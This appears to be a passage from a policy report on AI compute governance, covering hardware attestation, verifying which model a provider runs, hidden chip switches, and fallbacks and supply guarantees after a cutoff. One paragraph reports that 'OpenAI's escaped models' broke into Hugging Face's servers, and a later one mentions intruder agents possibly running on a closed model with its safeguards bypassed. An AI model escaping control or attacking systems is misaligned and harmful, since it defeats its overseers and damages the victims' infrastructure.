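In published tests on single H100s, the slowdown for language models has mostly been less than 10%, and very small for the largest models. Most of the delay comes from encrypting data as it moves between the server's main processor and the AI chip.

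Large models need several chips, but Ansari repeats an earlier paper's finding that the protected mode did not work across more than one AI chip. Nvidia now advertises multi-chip support for its Blackwell systems. A model such as Kimi K3, which needs at least eight B300s, would need that support to run in the protected mode.

Security is a more serious limit, because the host has physical access to the machine. In October 2025 researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, among others, published an attack called TEE.fail. They attached equipment costing less than $1,000 to a server's memory, extracted secret keys and used them to forge attestation reports. Unlike a large cloud company whose staff tried this, a government that had seized a data centre would have no reputation to lose.

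Ansari argues that hardware for verifying treaties should aim to make tampering visible rather than impossible, as seals on nuclear containers do. This is sensible for counting chips or recording how they were used, since inspectors can respond to a broken seal. It is less useful for weights, because someone may already have taken a copy by the time anyone sees the broken seal.

### Which model answered?

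A hospital that uses a hosted model is in a weaker position than any of these checkers, because it sees only the text it sends and the text it gets back. If the provider switched to a smaller model to save money, or stored the weights less precisely to save memory, the hospital would see only that the letters had become slightly worse.

When a model's weights are public, users can test whether a hosted service is running that model. They ask the service the same questions many times, ask a copy they know to be genuine, and compare the two sets of answers statistically. Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin did this for Meta's Llama models in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). Of the 31 commercial services they tested, 11 gave answers that differed from those of the original weights. Software faults or less precise weights can also cause such differences, so the result doesn't prove that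 the 11 companies cheated, but it does show that the model name a service gives is weak evidence of what it runs.

Users of a closed model have no genuine copy to compare it with. They can save its answers to a fixed set of questions and ask the same questions every month, which may show that something has changed but not what. A dishonest provider could recognise the test questions and use the full model only for those, but mixing them into ordinary work makes them harder to spot.

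Attestation could settle the question, because a signed report can identify the exact weights in use. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a second review, covers twenty methods for overseeing models in use and examines the services of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. None of the four companies let customers verify a model this way through its ordinary interface, although the hardware for it was already on sale. Apple has used a similar design for its own AI service since 2024. A phone using the service sends data only to servers whose software appears in a public log.

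A mathematical proof that a particular model produced a particular answer would remove the need to trust a chipmaker. Researchers have produced such proofs for small models, but proofs for the leading models take far too much computing power to be practical.

Promises about location are also hard for a user to check. According to Ansari, providers' logs record the region they sent a request to, but not the physical chip that answered it. Timing the reply would show only that a nearby machine responded, and that machine could have forwarded the request elsewhere. Only a timed signature from the chip that ran the model would show where it ran.

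Users have to rely on outside auditors to check most of a provider's promises. The large providers hold certificates from independent firms that examine their security and data handling. The certificates are stronger evidence than the provider's word, but auditors visit periodically and usually look at procedures rather than individual requests.

Ansari also asked how well the twenty methods would work against different opponents. Thirteen would be adequate against an unskilled user who misuses a model. None would be adequate against a state that runs the service itself and wants to deceive others, mainly because so many rely on records the operator produces. Providers have built good tools for monitoring their customers, who have few ways to check on the providers.

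### Hidden off-switches and surveillance in chips

Buyers may also want to check that chips contain no hidden controls. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips had any. American proposals to track chips appear to have added to Chinese concerns. Nvidia replied that its chips contain no "kill switches" or backdoors, according to Transformer, and argued that adding them would be a bad idea.

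The denial is plausible. No public evidence contradicts it, and Nvidia could lose most of its foreign customers if someone found a hidden switch. But a buyer can't verify it. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, and Ansari describes a proposed security lock that needs fewer than 40,000 of them, or less than one in two million. Petrie's design would openly put thousands of these locks on each chip to enforce agreements, but someone who wanted to hide a switch might need only one.

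Timing a signed reply works without an off-switch, and the Chip Security Act doesn't mandate one, but a later rule could link this check to an off-switch. Some researchers have proposed "region locking", in which a chip stops working if its location can't be verified. Others have suggested chips that slow to 1% of their normal speed when a government licence expires. Ansari thinks these ideas need years of development, and that many states would reject them because they would give one government too much power.

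A cautious buyer can run some chips offline for several months. This would reveal a switch that shuts a chip off unless it regularly receives permission to run, but not one that waits for a signal. A chip that stays offline could not receive that signal over the network, though.

Surveillance is somewhat easier to detect, because the information has to leave the building. The buyer's engineers can see how much data a server sends and to which addresses, even if they can't read it, and they can block connections they don't recognise. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it planned to publish the source code of Fleet Intelligence, a program that customers install. This would let customers check what the program collects, but not what the chip's built-in software does.

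Keeping the chips disconnected is the buyer's best protection against both dangers, but it conflicts with the exporter's checks, because a chip that has to answer a server in Singapore can't be cut off from the network. One compromise would be a gateway that lets through only the random number and the signed reply. The buyer's engineers could build it and inspect everything that passed, but they would still have to trust that nobody had hidden a command in the random number.

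## Fallbacks and supply guarantees for dependent users

A downstream user that can do little to check its supplier can still prepare to lose access. It can arrange a fallback, a substitute it can run if access ends, and most fallbacks need nobody's permission. It can also ask the supplier, or the supplier's government, for promises about when and how they may end access.

### What a user can arrange alone

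The Malaysian hospital uses a hosted model to draft its letters to patients. Its cheapest precaution is to download an open-weight model now, as Woodward and Rogoyski advise, because a government may later restrict the download. It should also save the model's code and a working version of the program that runs it.

The hospital also needs chips. It can own them, reserve them from a cloud company, or try to rent them once it loses the hosted model. Waiting is risky because other users who have lost the same model will be looking for chips too. For letters, the hospital could avoid the problem by choosing a smaller model that fits on the eight H100s it already has.

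A second supplier helps only if no single decision can cut off both. In June, companies that bought Anthropic's models through large cloud platforms lost access at the same time as Anthropic's direct customers, so buying the same model from two clouds would not have helped. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend at least two independent suppliers, preferably one American and one Chinese, plus an open-weight model running in the user's own country. Many hospitals could not lawfully send patients' records to a Chinese service, but they could run Chinese open-weight models on their own machines.

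A product sold as "sovereign" may not add an independent supplier. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) finds that most such products rely on foreign technology and often rearrange a customer's dependence without ending it.

In a June 2026 memorandum, the US president similarly told national-security agencies to use models from diverse suppliers and to keep operational control of their own systems.

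The user then has to rehearse switching to the fallback. On Energy's *Build for the Off Switch*, a commentator's blog post, suggests keeping the model's name in one replaceable setting and storing instructions, tests and records outside any single provider's system. The hospital could send one morning's letters to the fallback every three months, have doctors mark the results, and time how long the switch takes. A rehearsal might show, while the usual model still works, that the prompts need rewriting or that the server can't handle the load at nine o'clock.

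Hugging Face needed a fallback in July, after OpenAI's escaped models broke into its servers. Its security team first tried commercial hosted models, but their safeguards blocked the work because the evidence contained attack commands. The team then ran GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines. Ondrejka (2026) reports in *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It* that with it, the team reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, work that usually takes days. Ondrejka's company sells AI software to the military and would benefit from the looser access rules he wants. The case is good evidence that a model well short of the best can do demanding work, though nobody had cut off Hugging Face's access to the hosted models.

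### What a national fallback costs

Woodward and Rogoyski estimate what a state without a leading developer could buy. The figures in their unreviewed preprint are only orders of magnitude.

| What the state buys | Rough cost | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic machines that run open-weight or licensed models for government and critical services | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Withdrawal of a foreign hosted model |
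| Legal control of data and the power to audit AI systems | Modest, mainly for lawyers and institutions | Foreign access to sensitive data |
| Open-weight models adapted to national languages and needs | Less than $10 million per model | Neglect by commercial developers |
| Model testing and trained staff | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Inability to judge or run the models |

The range in the first row is plausible but gives little indication of how many people the machines could serve. At the spot price quoted earlier for eight B300s, $100 million would rent about 210 groups of eight for a year, and each group could run one copy of Kimi K3. That might be enough for a small country's ministries and hospitals, though not for all its businesses. By comparison, Woodward and Rogoyski estimate the capital cost of a 100,000-chip cluster for training leading models at $3 billion to $5 billion.

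These machines would provide a minimum level of service. Much of cyber defence, such as sorting alerts, reviewing code and deciding which flaws to repair first, doesn't require the best model, though finding new flaws before an attacker does may require it.

Britain is buying most of the items in the table. It has committed £2 billion to public computing power, and British companies are training an open-weight national model on Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol. But Isambard-AI draws about five megawatts, while a leading developer's training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. Cyprus Mail's *UK urged to build domestic tech capabilities or lose AI sovereignty* (2026) reports that the government's science advisers warned in October that Britain could become merely a "high-value AI customer". They recommended keeping access to the best foreign models while exploring a publicly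 governed British one.

In August the British government also ordered an urgent estimate of how much losing access to new American models would cost the economy, according to a Financial Times report relayed in Fakti.bg's *UK Urgently Assesses Economic Impact of Potential Loss of Access*.

### How much is a fallback worth?

Suppose a company has a 10% chance each year of an 18-day cutoff, about as long as the June shutdown, and would lose $2 million a day. Its expected loss is:

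0.10 × 18 × $2 million = $3.6 million a year

If a fallback would save 60% of that loss, it is worth up to:

0.60 × $3.6 million = $2.16 million a year

For that money the company could rent four groups of eight B300s all year at the same spot price. A hospital that would lose $5,000 a day has an expected loss of only $9,000 a year, so the fallback is worth at most $5,400, which would rent one such group for about four days. The hospital should therefore use chips it already has or share the cost with others.

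The 10% is only an assumption, because the United States has issued just one order of this kind. A company can instead calculate how likely a cutoff must be for a fallback to be worth its cost. A fallback that costs $1 million a year and saves $21.6 million in a cutoff breaks even at a yearly chance of about 4.6%. A company that could not survive losing $36 million at once should be willing to pay more than the average loss would justify.

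The value of a second supplier depends mostly on whether both suppliers fail at the same time. Suppose each has a 10% chance of an 18-day cutoff, and either can immediately take over all the company's work.

| Suppliers | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|
| One | $3.6 million |
| Two, with unrelated cutoffs | About $18,000 |
| Two, with half of each one's risk coming from orders that stop both | About $1.8 million |
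| Two, with every cutoff stopping both | $3.6 million |

If the cutoffs are unrelated, there is a 1% chance that both happen in the same year, and when they do, they overlap by only 0.9 days on average (18 × 18 ÷ 365). If half the risk comes from a shared government, the second supplier removes only about half of the expected loss. Two American developers might fit the second row for a company worried about contract disputes, but the last row for one worried about the US government.

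A fallback can fail at the same time as the supplier. If the fallback runs on rented chips and half of all cutoffs also stop the rental, its value falls from $2.16 million to $1.08 million a year.

### Pooled computing in Europe

Small states can share machines that none could afford alone. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, which the European Union set up in 2018 with national governments and private partners, buys and runs supercomputers. One of them, JUPITER in Germany, is among the ten most powerful in the world, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). EuroHPC is also developing 19 "AI Factories", which give researchers and companies computing power and technical help.

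ITPro's *EuroHPC selects Bull to lead €387m Lumi-AI supercomputer contract* reports that EuroHPC will pay half of the €387.8 million for a machine in Finland, and the group of organisations behind that AI Factory will pay the other half. Bull, a French state-owned company, leads the project, but the chips come from the American company AMD, so Europe would still need American permission to replace them.

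The EU is now planning seven much larger "gigafactories". It opened bidding in July 2026 and hopes to raise over €10 billion in public money and another €20 billion from private investors, according to Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories*. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) reported that only about €1 billion was firm when bidding opened. By then 18 of the 27 member states had promised about €3 billion, according to a Politico report relayed in Antena 3's *UE este gata să investească miliarde de euro pentru gigafabrici AI*. The Dutch government said its budget had no room for the commitment.

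EuroHPC expects to choose the winners in early 2027 and wants the sites running within 18 months, according to Mittelstand Cafe's *KI-Gigafabriken* (2026). The sites will therefore not help in a cutoff before the second half of 2028. The German research ministry describes sites with more than 100,000 AI chips. Seven of that size would have about 700,000 chips, while Woodward and Rogoyski count roughly 550,000 in SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 alone.

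Some fallback capacity could come from linking smaller sites. A Nordic and Baltic group that includes Nokia and the Swedish telecoms company Telia plans to connect existing data centres across borders, according to ITPro's *Nokia and Nscale team up on new Nordic AI compute consortium*. This suits a fallback fairly well, because separate copies of a model can answer requests at separate sites.

These machines cannot help in an emergency if paying customers already occupy them. The partners would have to agree in advance which work stops and whose work replaces it. They would also have to decide what happens to a country such as Romania, which has promised no money for the gigafactories. Garrido-Merchán treats pooled computing as a commons and, following Ostrom, warns that an arrangement is unstable if members can take without contributing. Ostrom's work concerned shared resources such as canals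 and fisheries, so this is only an analogy, but European governments would probably argue over the same problem in a crisis.

### Counter-leverage

Downstream states can also threaten to withhold something in return. Woodward and Rogoyski point to Dutch lithography machines, Taiwanese chip factories and Chinese lithium. They want governments to use such strengths when negotiating access to AI, but give no example of a government doing so.

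In April 2025 China restricted exports of rare-earth magnets, which carmakers and arms manufacturers need. In July the United States let Nvidia resume selling H20 chips to China, and Commerce Secretary Lutnick said the decision was part of the deal over magnets. Few countries could repeat this, because China supplies most of the world's rare-earth magnets and foreign factories began to run short within weeks.

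A Dutch ban on deliveries of ASML's lithography machines would affect chip production much more slowly. TSMC could keep making chips with the machines it already has, although these would eventually work less well without ASML's engineers and parts. The ban would also hurt ASML, the largest Dutch technology company, and every European buyer of TSMC's chips. The United States could retaliate directly, because ASML's California plant makes the light sources for its best machines.

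South Korea could have a faster effect by halting memory exports. Two Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, so a halt could slow Nvidia's production within months. But South Korea relies on the United States for its defence and has strong reasons not to try. Gulf states can offer or refuse energy for data centres, but they also depend on American protection.

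Europe's main strength is its market. A 2023 EU law allows the union to restrict trade, services and investment from a country that tries to coerce it, but the union had not used the law by the start of 2026. French President Emmanuel Macron made a milder threat at the G7 summit in June, saying nobody would buy American AI that might be shut off at any moment, according to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*.

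The leaders there discussed a scheme to give "trusted partner" countries or companies access to the best American models. They reached no agreement, and Washington turned down a separate request for a bilateral exemption, according to Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème*. The United States lifted the controls two weeks later, but American companies were also pressing it to do so. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September, no organisation outside the United States had access, according to a letter from the head of Britain's AI Security Institute quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The threat of lost sales had evidently not secured allied access to the most sensitive models.

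Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, found the June order somewhat encouraging because Anthropic could not cut off foreigners without cutting off Americans too. This protection may not last. If developers learn to check their customers' nationality, or work from a list of approved organisations, Washington will be able to cut off foreigners with much less disruption to Americans.

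Being able to switch models may be a more reliable source of leverage. The opinion piece *Access not ownership key to AI sovereignty outside US*, in The Asset, argues that cutting off one model is a weak threat against a country that can easily use another. A fallback can therefore make a cutoff less likely as well as less harmful, at least when the upstream state wants a concession, though it would not deter a state that wants to contain a danger.

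### Promises from the upstream party

ORF Middle East, a think tank, points out that foreign regulators cannot force an American company to supply their countries. A guarantee therefore has to come from a contract, the upstream state's own law or an agreement between governments. The table lists the main ideas and who has proposed them for AI.

| Guarantee | What the upstream party would promise | Who proposes it |
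|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | To say in advance what would lead it to restrict a model | De Mooy; Woodward and Rogoyski |
| Notice and consultation | To talk to allied governments before it acts | Woodward and Rogoyski |
| Narrow emergency powers | To limit how long an order lasts and whom it covers | Center for American Progress, on duration; Woodward and Rogoyski, on exceptions for allies |
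| Appeal | To let an independent body review the order | Center for American Progress, through the courts |
| Continuity clause | To keep supplying, or help the user buy a substitute | Woodward and Rogoyski |
| Weights in escrow | To leave a copy with a third party, which releases it under agreed conditions | An analogy with commercial software |
| Shared reserve of computing power | To let users draw on spare chips after a cutoff | An analogy with the nuclear fuel bank |

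In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that governments may need to review powerful models before release. She wants the process to have published thresholds, fixed deadlines, understandable outcomes and someone accountable for them. A published threshold, like those in the export rules for chips, would help foreign users even if it never stopped an order, because a hospital that knew which models were likely to face restrictions could choose a less powerful one for its letters.

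Notice helps most when a user has already prepared. With two weeks' warning, a company with a tested fallback could switch without losing a day's work, while one without would still be looking for chips. The UN Watercourses Convention's six-month notice period would be much too long to wait before restricting a model that helps attackers, but its exception for urgent projects suggests a workable rule. A state could give notice of ordinary restrictions and, in an emergency, act first and consult within days.

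Emergency orders could also spare the users who most need the model. Woodward and Rogoyski want developers to arrange for allied cyber agencies, incident responders and operators of critical services to keep their access when others lose it. If governments had agreed on a list of allied defenders before the June order, Anthropic could have left their accounts open from the first evening. But a list known in advance would show attackers which accounts to steal.

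An appeal would need to move faster than an ordinary lawsuit. A reviewer might have to decide within a few days whether the order could stay in force, and leave compensation until later. Woodward and Rogoyski ask for "remedies" without specifying them, and a refund of fees would do little for a company that had lost $36 million.

Continuity clauses can protect customers well against a supplier's commercial decisions. For example, a developer could agree to keep a model running for twelve months or help a customer move elsewhere. But protection against a government order would have to come from an agreement between states. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest adding enforceable guarantees to American export packages, along with a right to buy a substitute. Buyers have the most influence over such terms before they choose a supplier, and Chinese open-weight models strengthen their position.

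### Weights in escrow and a reserve of chips

Business customers already use escrow for ordinary software. The supplier leaves its source code with an independent company, which releases the code if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops maintaining the product. The same arrangement is easy to imagine for model weights, though Woodward and Rogoyski do not propose it.

A developer could store encrypted weights on a server in the customer's country and divide the key into three parts, any two of which would unlock the weights. The developer, the customer's government and a neutral company would each hold one part. If the developer went bankrupt, the other two could release the model.

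Holding a copy of the weights in escrow would protect the hospital best against a bankruptcy or a discontinued product. It would probably fail against a US government order, because the government could forbid an American escrow company to hand over its part of the key. A company outside US jurisdiction might be able to act, but a developer would be less willing to deposit the weights there. The copy would also need updating with each new version, and the hospital would still need suitable chips to run it.

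A reserve of computing power could provide the chips. As with the fuel bank in Kazakhstan, member states would agree in advance on the conditions for using the reserve, and a manager would release chips without a political vote. Unlike uranium, chips lose value quickly even when idle. The reserve should therefore run useful work, such as research jobs, that can pause at short notice when a member needs the machines.

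How large the reserve must be depends on whether its members lose access together. Suppose 100 hospitals each have a 10% yearly chance of an 18-day cutoff and would each need one server during it. If the cutoffs are unrelated, the hospitals use an average of about half a server at any time, and three would be enough more than 99% of the time. If one order cuts off every hospital at once, they need 100 servers. A small reserve could therefore protect members very well against company failures and contract disputes, but to protect them against a foreign government's order, it would have to be about as large as their combined needs.

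### Can such promises hold?

A supply guarantee can cover a level of service rather than a particular model, since no responsible developer could promise to keep serving a model whatever anyone later discovered about it. The developer could promise to offer an older or more limited model within a day of withdrawing the new one. Anthropic in effect provided this fallback in June by leaving its other models on. That would satisfy a hospital that uses the model to write letters. It would be much less useful to a security team that needs the dangerous ability itself, so such teams need the exceptions for defenders more than a supply guarantee.

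Guarantees are also weakest in a crisis, when users need them most. Britain's AI Security Institute says it has long-standing arrangements to test models from the major developers, but in September the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models until American officials had tested them. A senior official told Politico, "they're American companies and this has been our policy". Penalties, reciprocal commitments and a reputation for reliability give a government reasons to keep its promises, but a government that fears a serious attack may break them anyway.

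This is a good reason not to rely on a guarantee alone, but guarantees can still prevent or shorten the many interruptions caused by price rises, dropped products or hasty decisions by officials.

Another objection is that fallbacks spread the abilities that controls were meant to contain. Hugging Face's investigators could not tell whether the intruder's agents ran on an unrestricted open-weight model or a closed model with its safeguards bypassed. Gomes argues that more users would stay on services monitored for misuse if those services were affordable, though determined attackers would still go elsewhere.

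The objection that fallbacks make misuse easier has little force against a hospital saving a public model, because attackers can download the same file. It is somewhat stronger against a shared reserve of chips, which a member could use to train or run something harmful, so the managers would need to control which programs run there. It is strongest against escrow, which would give thieves more places to steal closed weights from. A developer could reduce that danger by depositing only older models that open-weight models had caught up with, but by then the hospital could download an open-weight model instead.
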